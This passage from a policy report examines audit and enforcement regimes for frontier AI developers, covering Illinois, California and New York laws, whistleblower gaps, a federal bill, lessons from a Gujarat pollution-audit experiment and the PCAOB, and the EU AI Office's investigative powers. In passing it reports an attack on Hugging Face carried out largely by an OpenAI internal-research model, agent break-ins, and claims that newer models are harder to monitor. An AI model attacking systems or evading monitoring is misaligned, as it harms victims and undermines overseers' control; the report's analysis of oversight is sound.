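Illinois developers will need auditors from January 2028, but California's criteria are due only around then, and its registry may come a year later. According to MLex (2026), BSA, a software industry group, objects that California is creating an auditing regime before the necessary infrastructure exists, and wants the state to build on national and international standards. The objection has some merit, but it applies more to Illinois, which will require audits first, whereas California is building some of the infrastructure. Standards might also develop very slowly if no company had to be audited, because few auditors would have any practice.

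New York's RAISE Act relies more on public officials. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to assess large frontier developers and report annually. The office is closer to a standing body than anything in the Illinois act, because it will have continuing responsibility for the same few companies. How much it can learn will depend on its staff and the information it can obtain, and New York does not require the companies to give it an independent audit.

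Virginia's HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how an existing or new state agency could license IVOs. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that legislators will consider a bill in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that helped with the Illinois and California measures, so its forecast may be optimistic.

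### Whistleblowers

An auditor who visits once a year may not know what to ask for, but employees often do. In California, which does not require audits, employees may be the state's best source of evidence that a company has broken its own rules. SB 53 protects any employee who tells the authorities about a suspected violation of the law, such as a misleading safety statement or an unreported incident. It also protects "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law.

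LawAI, the institute where Arnold and Llerena work, identifies several gaps:

- Nobody knows exactly who is a covered employee. The term might include everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team.
- Contractors have no protection, although developers often use them to test models. Outside evaluation companies have none either.
- The threshold for a catastrophic risk is mass casualties or enormous damage from a single incident, which an employee may find very hard to estimate before anything has happened.
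- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the whistleblower can also sue for damages.

The lack of whistleblower protection for outside evaluators matters most for audits. A METR employee who saw something alarming inside a company would have to weigh a confidentiality agreement and the loss of future access before reporting it, without the protection that the company's own staff have. AB 1405 protects whistleblowers who work for a registered auditor from retaliation by that auditor, but it would not stop a developer from ending the auditor's contract.

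SB 53 also lets covered employees use the company's internal reporting channel if they act in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her. Illinois copied both standards, but it also amended its general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations, which may narrow the gap.

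### The federal bills

Congress has considered a national audit requirement since at least June 2026, when a draft of the Great American AI Act proposed that licensed organisations audit frontier developers twice a year, with possible referral to the Attorney General. The audit provisions then moved into a smaller bill, H.R. 9925, known as the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the broader draft.

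Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), which promotes independent verification and sponsored SB 813, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for such verification.

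Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, considers the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. The Hugging Face investigation supports his point about records, because it depended on transcripts that OpenAI had kept. If an audit law doesn't require logs, each company decides which records to keep.

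The main dispute is about state law. The bill would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning the transparency of frontier risks, third-party audits or incident reports. Its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Undergoing 50 different audits would waste a company's effort, and good auditors are scarce. But if the federal requirement were weak, states could not impose a stricter one. If the bill passed in its July form before 2028, it could displace the Illinois audit requirement before anyone had completed an audit under it.

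Illinois has a less drastic way to avoid duplicate audits. A developer may follow a federal law instead of the state's if Illinois officials find that the federal requirements, including those for independent audits, are substantially equivalent or stricter. The developer then needs only one audit. The FRONTIER Act would eliminate this comparison of federal and state requirements.

OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois act and both of California's September laws, and both want federal standards for audits. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement, with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. He added that California could help establish the rules if Congress did not act. The companies have an interest in a single set of rules, but their support for state laws suggests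 that they are not calling for federal rules merely to delay audits.

MLex reported on 10 September that the FRONTIER Act had not advanced. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, expects the states to continue regardless and predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". The separate House bill on security audits would have the Commerce Department accredit the auditors.

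### Public or private auditors

Most of these measures assume that private organisations will do the auditing. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, questioned this assumption by comparing audit regimes in nine industries. They found that the best division of work depends on the conditions in each industry, and based their advice for AI on three of them:

1. **Risk.** A missed fault in an advanced model could harm many people who have no contract with the developer or its auditor.
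2. **Sensitivity of information.** An auditor may need to see model weights or details of dangerous capabilities.
3. **Cost of verification.** Checking a developer's claims about safety takes rare skills and a great deal of computing power, so an auditor under commercial pressure may be tempted to check less.

All three favour public involvement in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially when auditors need partial or full access to a model's internal workings. Stein and colleagues would leave other work to private firms under public oversight, including tests that use only a model's outputs and reviews of governance and security, for which other industries have established methods.

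By this standard, Illinois was right to give its audit to private firms, because checking whether a company follows its own framework is largely a review of governance. But Illinois provides little public oversight. No official approves the auditors or inspects their work, and the state normally sees only a redacted report. California is creating public oversight but does not make audits compulsory. None of these states gives a public body a clear right to test a model's internals, which is the work Stein and colleagues most want a public body to do.

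The usual analogy with financial auditing also supports a mixture. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came to light. The Transparency Coalition cites this as evidence that auditors stake their reputation on each opinion, but that risk did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. An AI equivalent would examine a sample of each auditor's work, including evidence the developer redacted from the public version.

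A public auditor also has weaknesses. Stein and colleagues estimate that one might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union. It could be as large as the whole NTSB, and would have to compete for staff with some of the world's richest companies. Individual states could hardly manage this. A federal agency might, but an administration can quickly end an inquiry, as the dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board's members in 2025 showed. The federal government is also a customer of the companies it would audit.

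Private firms can hire faster and pay more than governments can, and a developer that disliked its auditors could not wait for an election to change them. But it could choose a different firm, which gives an auditor that wants next year's contract a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but it does not forbid replacing an auditor whose last report was too critical. California's criteria for IVOs also allow the company under assessment to pay for the assessment.

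## What a pollution-audit experiment in India shows about auditor independence

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company it audits can choose, pay and replace it. This applies to financial audits and to the audits of AI developers that Illinois will require. The resulting distortion is usually hard to measure because nobody knows what an honest auditor would have found. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat could measure it because they could send someone else to the same factories to repeat the pollution readings.

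### The old audit system in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the plant and the regulator.

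As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them only cursorily. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up.

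### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed average of 45,000 rupees |
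| Checks on readings | Almost none | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of them, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |

The researchers had raised the pool's money for the study, so the plants under the new system did not pay for their audits. A permanent scheme would need a levy or public funds.

The repeat readings, or back-checks, came from colleges that audited a different class of plants and so did not compete with the auditors. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same spot, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but an auditor whose readings are consistently lower than the back-checks is probably under-reporting.

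In the second year, the researchers used the back-checks to set the auditors' pay. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary. They averaged these differences separately for water and air:

score = (water average + air average) ÷ 2

A score of 0 meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

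### How the back-checks exposed false reports

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gases, and that 73% of the plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. If the plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster just below the limit.

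Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared reports from the same firm, readings from plants under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The improvement therefore came from the same firms reporting more truthfully once honesty no longer lost them business, rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

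Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audit visits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

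The regulator's penalties probably explain why accurate audit reports led only the worst polluters to clean up. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10% of cases.

### What the experiment could not separate

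The experiment tested the new system as a single package, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, payment from a central pool, the higher fee or the back-checks. The sample was too small to test each separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of them would work alone. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. Back-checks would have less effect if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

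Pay based on accuracy began a year after the other changes, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system and the existing trend. But all the auditors in the new system got the incentive at once, so something else could have caused the rise.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if they worked alongside them for longer. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, a figure that is mostly a guess about the value of cleaner air and water.

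### Why extra inspections did little

The same team ran another experiment alongside the first, using the regulator's own inspectors. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, 481 of 960 plants received extra inspections. Each was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. This more than doubled the number of inspections, but the 2018 paper of the same name by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that it increased compliance only slightly.

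The problem was that the extra visits went to plants at random. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year but might make ten visits a year to a plant it expected to be among the dirtiest. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the ones it chose. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about the plants.

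Assigning auditors at random therefore prevents a company from shopping for a lenient one, but choosing what to inspect at random wastes visits on places where little is wrong. There are few enough frontier developers to audit them all every year, so auditors would only have to choose which models, teams and records to examine within each company. The Gujarat results support letting auditors follow their suspicions, perhaps with a few random checks so that a company cannot predict where they will look.

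### Financial auditing after Enron

After Enron collapsed, Congress left companies free to choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly. Congress did not adopt the idea and relied instead on the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

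Besides inspecting audit firms, the board sets auditing standards and disciplines firms that break the rules. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and publishes a report each time. Inspectors select particular audits, mostly those they consider risky, and examine whether the auditor had gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The colleges in Gujarat instead checked auditors by measuring the pollution again. PCAOB's *Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), one of the board's inspection reports, cautions that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong.

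Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

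The rate for all inspected firms was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. A random sample of audits would probably have produced lower rates, but these are still high for a profession that has been inspected for two decades.

The sudden improvement in 2025 is disputed. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, calls the results meaningful progress. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, questions the results because the combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8%, when earlier trends pointed to between 14% and 17%. The post suggests that the board or the SEC removed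 findings that the inspectors had proposed, but calls this speculation because the process is confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether the auditors improved or the inspections became more lenient.

Confidentiality also limits what investors learn about how a firm is run. PCAOB's *KPMG LLP* (2026) explains that the board may publish its criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. This encourages firms to fix problems quickly, but clients may never hear about those problems.

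The suspicion of leniency arose partly because the board had lost much of its political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The board's chair was forced out that July, and the SEC has since replaced all but one of the members. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

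The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026 (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026*, 2025). The board has approved $350 million for 2027, which still needed the SEC's consent in late November (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). It has also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). An AI audit regime that relied on a similar board would need to protect the board's budget and members as well as give it powers.

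### Random assignment with four developers and three auditors

Suppose a public agency wanted to use the Gujarat system for four AI developers, called Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. Only three auditors are qualified. Quill has enough staff for two audits, and Rook and Stone each have enough for one.

There are 12 ways to divide the work, and the agency could pick one by lottery. But Rook helped to design Cedar's safety controls, so it cannot audit Cedar, which rules out three of the 12. In the remaining nine, Cedar gets Quill six times and Stone three times. If Stone also had a conflict, perhaps because one of its partners was negotiating for a job at Cedar, Quill would be the only one of the three auditors left for Cedar, and everybody would know the assignment in advance. Gujarat could handle a few conflicts of interest more easily because it had 42 audit firms in the first year of the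 experiment.

Each developer pays $2 million into a pool, and the agency pays the auditors a fixed $1.8 million per audit. With four developers, that leaves $800,000 for back-checks. The agency samples claims from all four audits, because repeating one whole audit a year would leave most of the auditors' work unchecked. Suppose each report contains 50 factual claims that a second team can verify, such as how many employees have access to the model weights. After the report is finished, that team picks ten of them at random. If the auditor got five of the 50 wrong, the team has about a 69% chance of picking at least one of the errors. If only one was wrong, the chance is 20%.

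The second team should not come from a rival auditor. If Rook checked Quill this year and Quill might check Rook next year, both would have a reason to be lenient. A public testing institute would be a better choice, provided it had the staff and the same access as the auditors.

### What carries over to AI and what does not

The easiest part of the system to copy would be making the auditor's income independent of the developer's approval. This would address the fee problem in any audit that a developer now commissions. It would also help evaluators that depend on invitations, such as METR, if the law required developers to admit whichever auditor they were assigned.

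Back-checks are harder to copy in AI audits. A pollution reading is easy to repeat, and the law sets a limit for it. Some claims about AI can be checked in a similar way. A second team can recount the computing power used for training, compare the date of a safety test with the date of a release, or rerun a benchmark. A conclusion that a model's catastrophic risk is low is harder to check, because there is often no agreed limit to compare it with, and a second assessment could take months and require the same scarce experts. Even then, two honest teams might disagree, since results can depend heavily on the method, as METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration did.

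Paying auditors to match a second opinion would be a mistake in such cases, because it would reward them for guessing the other team's conclusion. The PCAOB's method is more suitable. Its inspectors check whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion, and an AI inspector could do the same without knowing the true level of risk. This is a weaker test than measuring the pollution again, because a well-documented audit can still reach the wrong conclusion.

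Yearly reassignment would also waste effort, because an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of effort. A fixed three-year term that the developer could not shorten or renew would keep most of the benefit. It would also limit how many competing developers' secrets each auditor saw, which matters if only three firms do all the audits.

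Finally, a company can avoid even a well-designed audit by not taking part. About 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no report in a given year, usually claiming that the rules did not apply to them, and the new system did not change that share. An AI developer could make the same claim by disputing how much computing power it had used, so the agency would have to verify which developers are covered before it held the lottery.

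## The European Commission's power to investigate AI model providers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, test the models, order companies to withdraw them, and impose fines. No US audit law gives a public body comparable powers. The Commission exercises its powers through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not a separate agency. By early December 2026, it had publicly used only the mildest power, requesting information.

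The powers come from the EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages. Model providers have had obligations since 2 August 2025, but the article on fines did not apply until August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that full enforcement against models already on the market in August 2025 begins only in August 2027.

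The Act's strictest obligations apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses such a risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 but left the articles on investigating and fining model providers unchanged.

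### The powers in order

| Article | When it applies | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel has reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk | An alert to the AI Office |
| 91 | The Commission needs information to assess compliance | A request for documents or information |
| 92 | That information is insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigating | An evaluation with access to the model |
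| 93 | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | An order to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 94 | The Commission is about to take a measure | A right for the provider to be heard first |
| 101 | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | A fine |

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, whose two-year terms began in June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. An alert needs a simple majority of all members (SpringLex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*), so at least 31 have to agree. The panel must also give facts and reasons, according to the *Article 90* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The Commission can act without an alert,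 for example after a complaint from a company that builds products on the model.

Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The Commission can demand risk reductions only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers adequate commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

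Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows. According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, the Commission must hear the provider before taking a measure, except in an emergency. The product law gives the provider at least ten working days to be heard.

Articles 91 to 93 do not mention entering premises, questioning staff or ordering a company to preserve its records. The Digital Omnibus adds these powers for AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company has built on its own model. AI Office officials may now enter business premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. They can also order a company to retain data, and can impose daily penalties if it resists. But most frontier developers keep their main research offices in the United States, and an agent being tested internally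 may not count as a system on the market, so the new powers might not have secured the evidence in the Hugging Face case.

### Access to models and the choice of experts

The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August. The Act itself mentions only programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The regulation spells out that access can include:

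- the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The Commission decides which of these an evaluation needs and sets the deadline. It can also require a minimum speed and capacity, so that a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to use. A provider may have to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This prevents the provider from learning which tests they run, but it may also leave fewer records if a result is later disputed.

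If the Act covered a model like the one that METR and Redwood could not test, the Commission could demand to run it. However, the regulation does not require a company to keep a retired model in working order.

When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a provider, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. Experts must declare their interests, remain independent during the appointment and protect confidential material. The Commission can recruit experts through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

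The regulation also gives a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the answer can't exceed 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, but the total can't exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

### What changed from the draft

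The Commission published a draft in March 2026. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the draft gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. The final text gives them a week more. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, supported the broad access powers and asked for seven changes.

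| What the institute asked for | What the final text provides |
|---|---|
| Stricter rules on experts' ties to the industry | A declaration of interests and a power to dismiss experts, but no ban on joining a provider afterwards |
| Emergency measures at any stage, explicitly including models already on sale | Emergency measures only before formal proceedings open, with no explicit mention of models on sale |
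| Confidentiality for companies that complain | No specific rule |
| Grounds and limits for daily penalties on model providers | None |
| Published summaries of evaluations, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | Neither |
| Evaluations long enough for the model's complexity and risk | No minimum length |
| Access to versions of a model without its safeguards | No explicit mention, though providers may not impose constraints that materially impede an evaluation |

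The institute got part of its first request and little else. Its advice would have let experts move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, while qualified candidates are scarce, and only after that would it have excluded people with a conflict of interest in the previous year. The Commission instead weighs each case, which helps with recruitment but makes it harder for outsiders to predict or challenge its choices.

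More seriously, the Commission has no duty to publish its evaluations. It could evaluate a model, find a problem, settle it in private talks and publish nothing. METR's readers at least learned what kind of evidence Anthropic had withheld. By contrast, in cases about AI systems, the Digital Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments.

### A case from alert to fine

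Suppose a company called Marlin sells a model in the EU and had a worldwide turnover of €20 billion in 2027. In February 2028, researchers publish evidence that the model helps amateurs break into hospital networks. Thirty-four members of the scientific panel vote for an alert. The AI Office informs the Board and asks Marlin for its risk assessment and test results. Marlin sends a summary that leaves out the worst results.

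The Commission finds the summary inadequate, consults the Board and orders an evaluation. Marlin has 15 days to provide the weights and an account with an engineer's permissions. The company objects to one of the two experts because she worked for a competitor the previous year, but the Commission keeps her after considering the objection.

In June the experts report that the safeguards are easy to remove. They also find the missing test results on Marlin's systems. Marlin offers to fix the safeguards within a year, which the Commission considers too slow. After giving Marlin ten working days to comment, the Commission tells it to restrict access to the model until the fix is ready, but Marlin keeps selling the model.

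The Commission opens formal proceedings in September and sends its preliminary findings. Marlin's outside lawyers and technical experts can now read the file, including material too confidential for Marlin's own staff. Marlin replies within the 21 days, and in December the Commission fines it. The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

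3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The maximum fine is about eleven days of Marlin's turnover. The actual fine could be much lower, since the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. In Illinois, the maximum for a first violation would be $1 million.

The 3% ceiling also applies to refusing access and giving misleading information, so the maximum fine for hiding evidence is the same as for the offence itself. The current text of the Act contains no lower ceiling for such refusals, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives one of 1%.

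### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* puts the number of recipients at over 30. The Commission did not name them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that it had left out some providers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

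In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. In the Digital Omnibus, a "simple request" is one that a company may decline to answer, provided any answer it gives is correct. The article on fines makes no such exception for model providers, so ignoring one of these letters would be risky.

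In September, after more news about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

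By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions go well beyond the terms that OpenAI set for METR and Redwood. An open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

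No panel alert, model evaluation, order or fining proceeding appears to have become public by early December 2026.

Bot Mutiny also reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a model that OpenAI kept for internal research carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. But the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks that stem from development as well as from sale and use. The attack happened about three weeks before the Commission could impose fines, and OpenAI would surely point this out in court. An investigation of what the companies have done since August would avoid that timing problem.

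### Whether the Commission is independent enough

The Commission is independent of the companies it investigates, since they neither pay it nor choose it, but it is weakened by being a political executive with other aims. Its proposal for amending the Act, published by the Council of the EU, describes the Act's purpose as promoting innovation and the uptake of AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission has had a special envoy for industrial AI since June 2026, and it is preparing a strategy to increase the use of AI in European industry. It also negotiates with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

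The Commission therefore decides whether an alert leads to an inquiry, which experts to appoint, and whether to fine the provider. The Court of Justice can review a fine, but a decision not to act is much harder to challenge. The European Ombudsman can investigate maladministration but cannot overrule the Commission. If a model caused harm after its provider had spent months in talks with the Commission's AI Office, the Commission would have to judge its own supervision. The NTSB avoids this conflict because it does not regulate the industries it investigates.

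Some national authorities have more formal protection. Ireland planned its own AI Office as an independent statutory body, to open by August 2026. Such a body can refuse a minister's instructions about a particular case, although it may still depend on government funding. However, Ireland's office cannot investigate model providers, even those with European headquarters in Dublin, because only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. If a national authority suspects a breach in an AI system that the Commission supervises, it can ask the Commission's AI Office to act, which must say within four months whether it will.

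The Commission defends its approach partly on practical grounds. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which it published, calls technical talks with providers the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient. Talks can be faster than litigation, and the AI Office held them for a year before it could compel anyone. A single EU supervisor also saves companies from 27 separate inquiries and can afford specialists that a small country could not. The Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. It has also shown that it is willing to confront large American companies, fining Google more than €4 billion in a 2018 competition case.

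That record is good evidence that the Commission is willing to impose fines, but competition cases often take years. Its preference for private talks also makes it difficult to distinguish patient supervision from reluctance to act. Requiring the Commission to publish its reasons whenever it declines to act on a panel alert would help, and could be done without a new agency.

### Powers over public authorities

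The Act also regulates AI that governments use, mainly through national market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems on the market or in use comply. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who receives welfare benefits, these authorities can demand documentation and training data. They can also obtain source code if other ways of checking compliance have failed. For high-risk systems in policing, migration and justice, the Act assigns this role to data protection authorities or to bodies with equivalent guarantees of independence. The AI Office has no authority over systems that police forces and border agencies provide, even if those systems run on a model it supervises.

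The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk uses, such as welfare and policing, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agency could therefore run an old benefits algorithm for years before these rules applied, which leaves much of the oversight to national auditors and ombudsmen. The Act's bans on certain practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

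Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, obtain documentation that the Act requires. If the documentation is not enough to show whether a system violated someone's rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. Since the Digital Omnibus, they have to request documents through that authority, which must provide them without undue delay. They can still ask an agency directly where other laws allow it. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* had sought assurance that such bodies could obtain, understand and use the documents promptly. The final text requires accessible language and a machine-readable format, but a slow authority could still delay an urgent case.

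The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority, oversees the AI systems that EU institutions use, including the Commission's own. It can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a banned practice and up to €750,000 for most other breaches. It does not supervise how the Commission enforces the AI Act against model providers.

Police and migration authorities that develop their own high-risk systems may keep the technical documentation on their premises, where only inspectors with the right security clearance can read it. They also register these systems in a non-public part of the EU database. The Act does not apply at all to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a state agency or a private contractor runs them. If an intelligence service shares a system with ordinary police, the Act still covers its use for police work,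 but an inspector may have difficulty finding out that the system exists.

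## How Dutch and Australian watchdogs examined welfare algorithms

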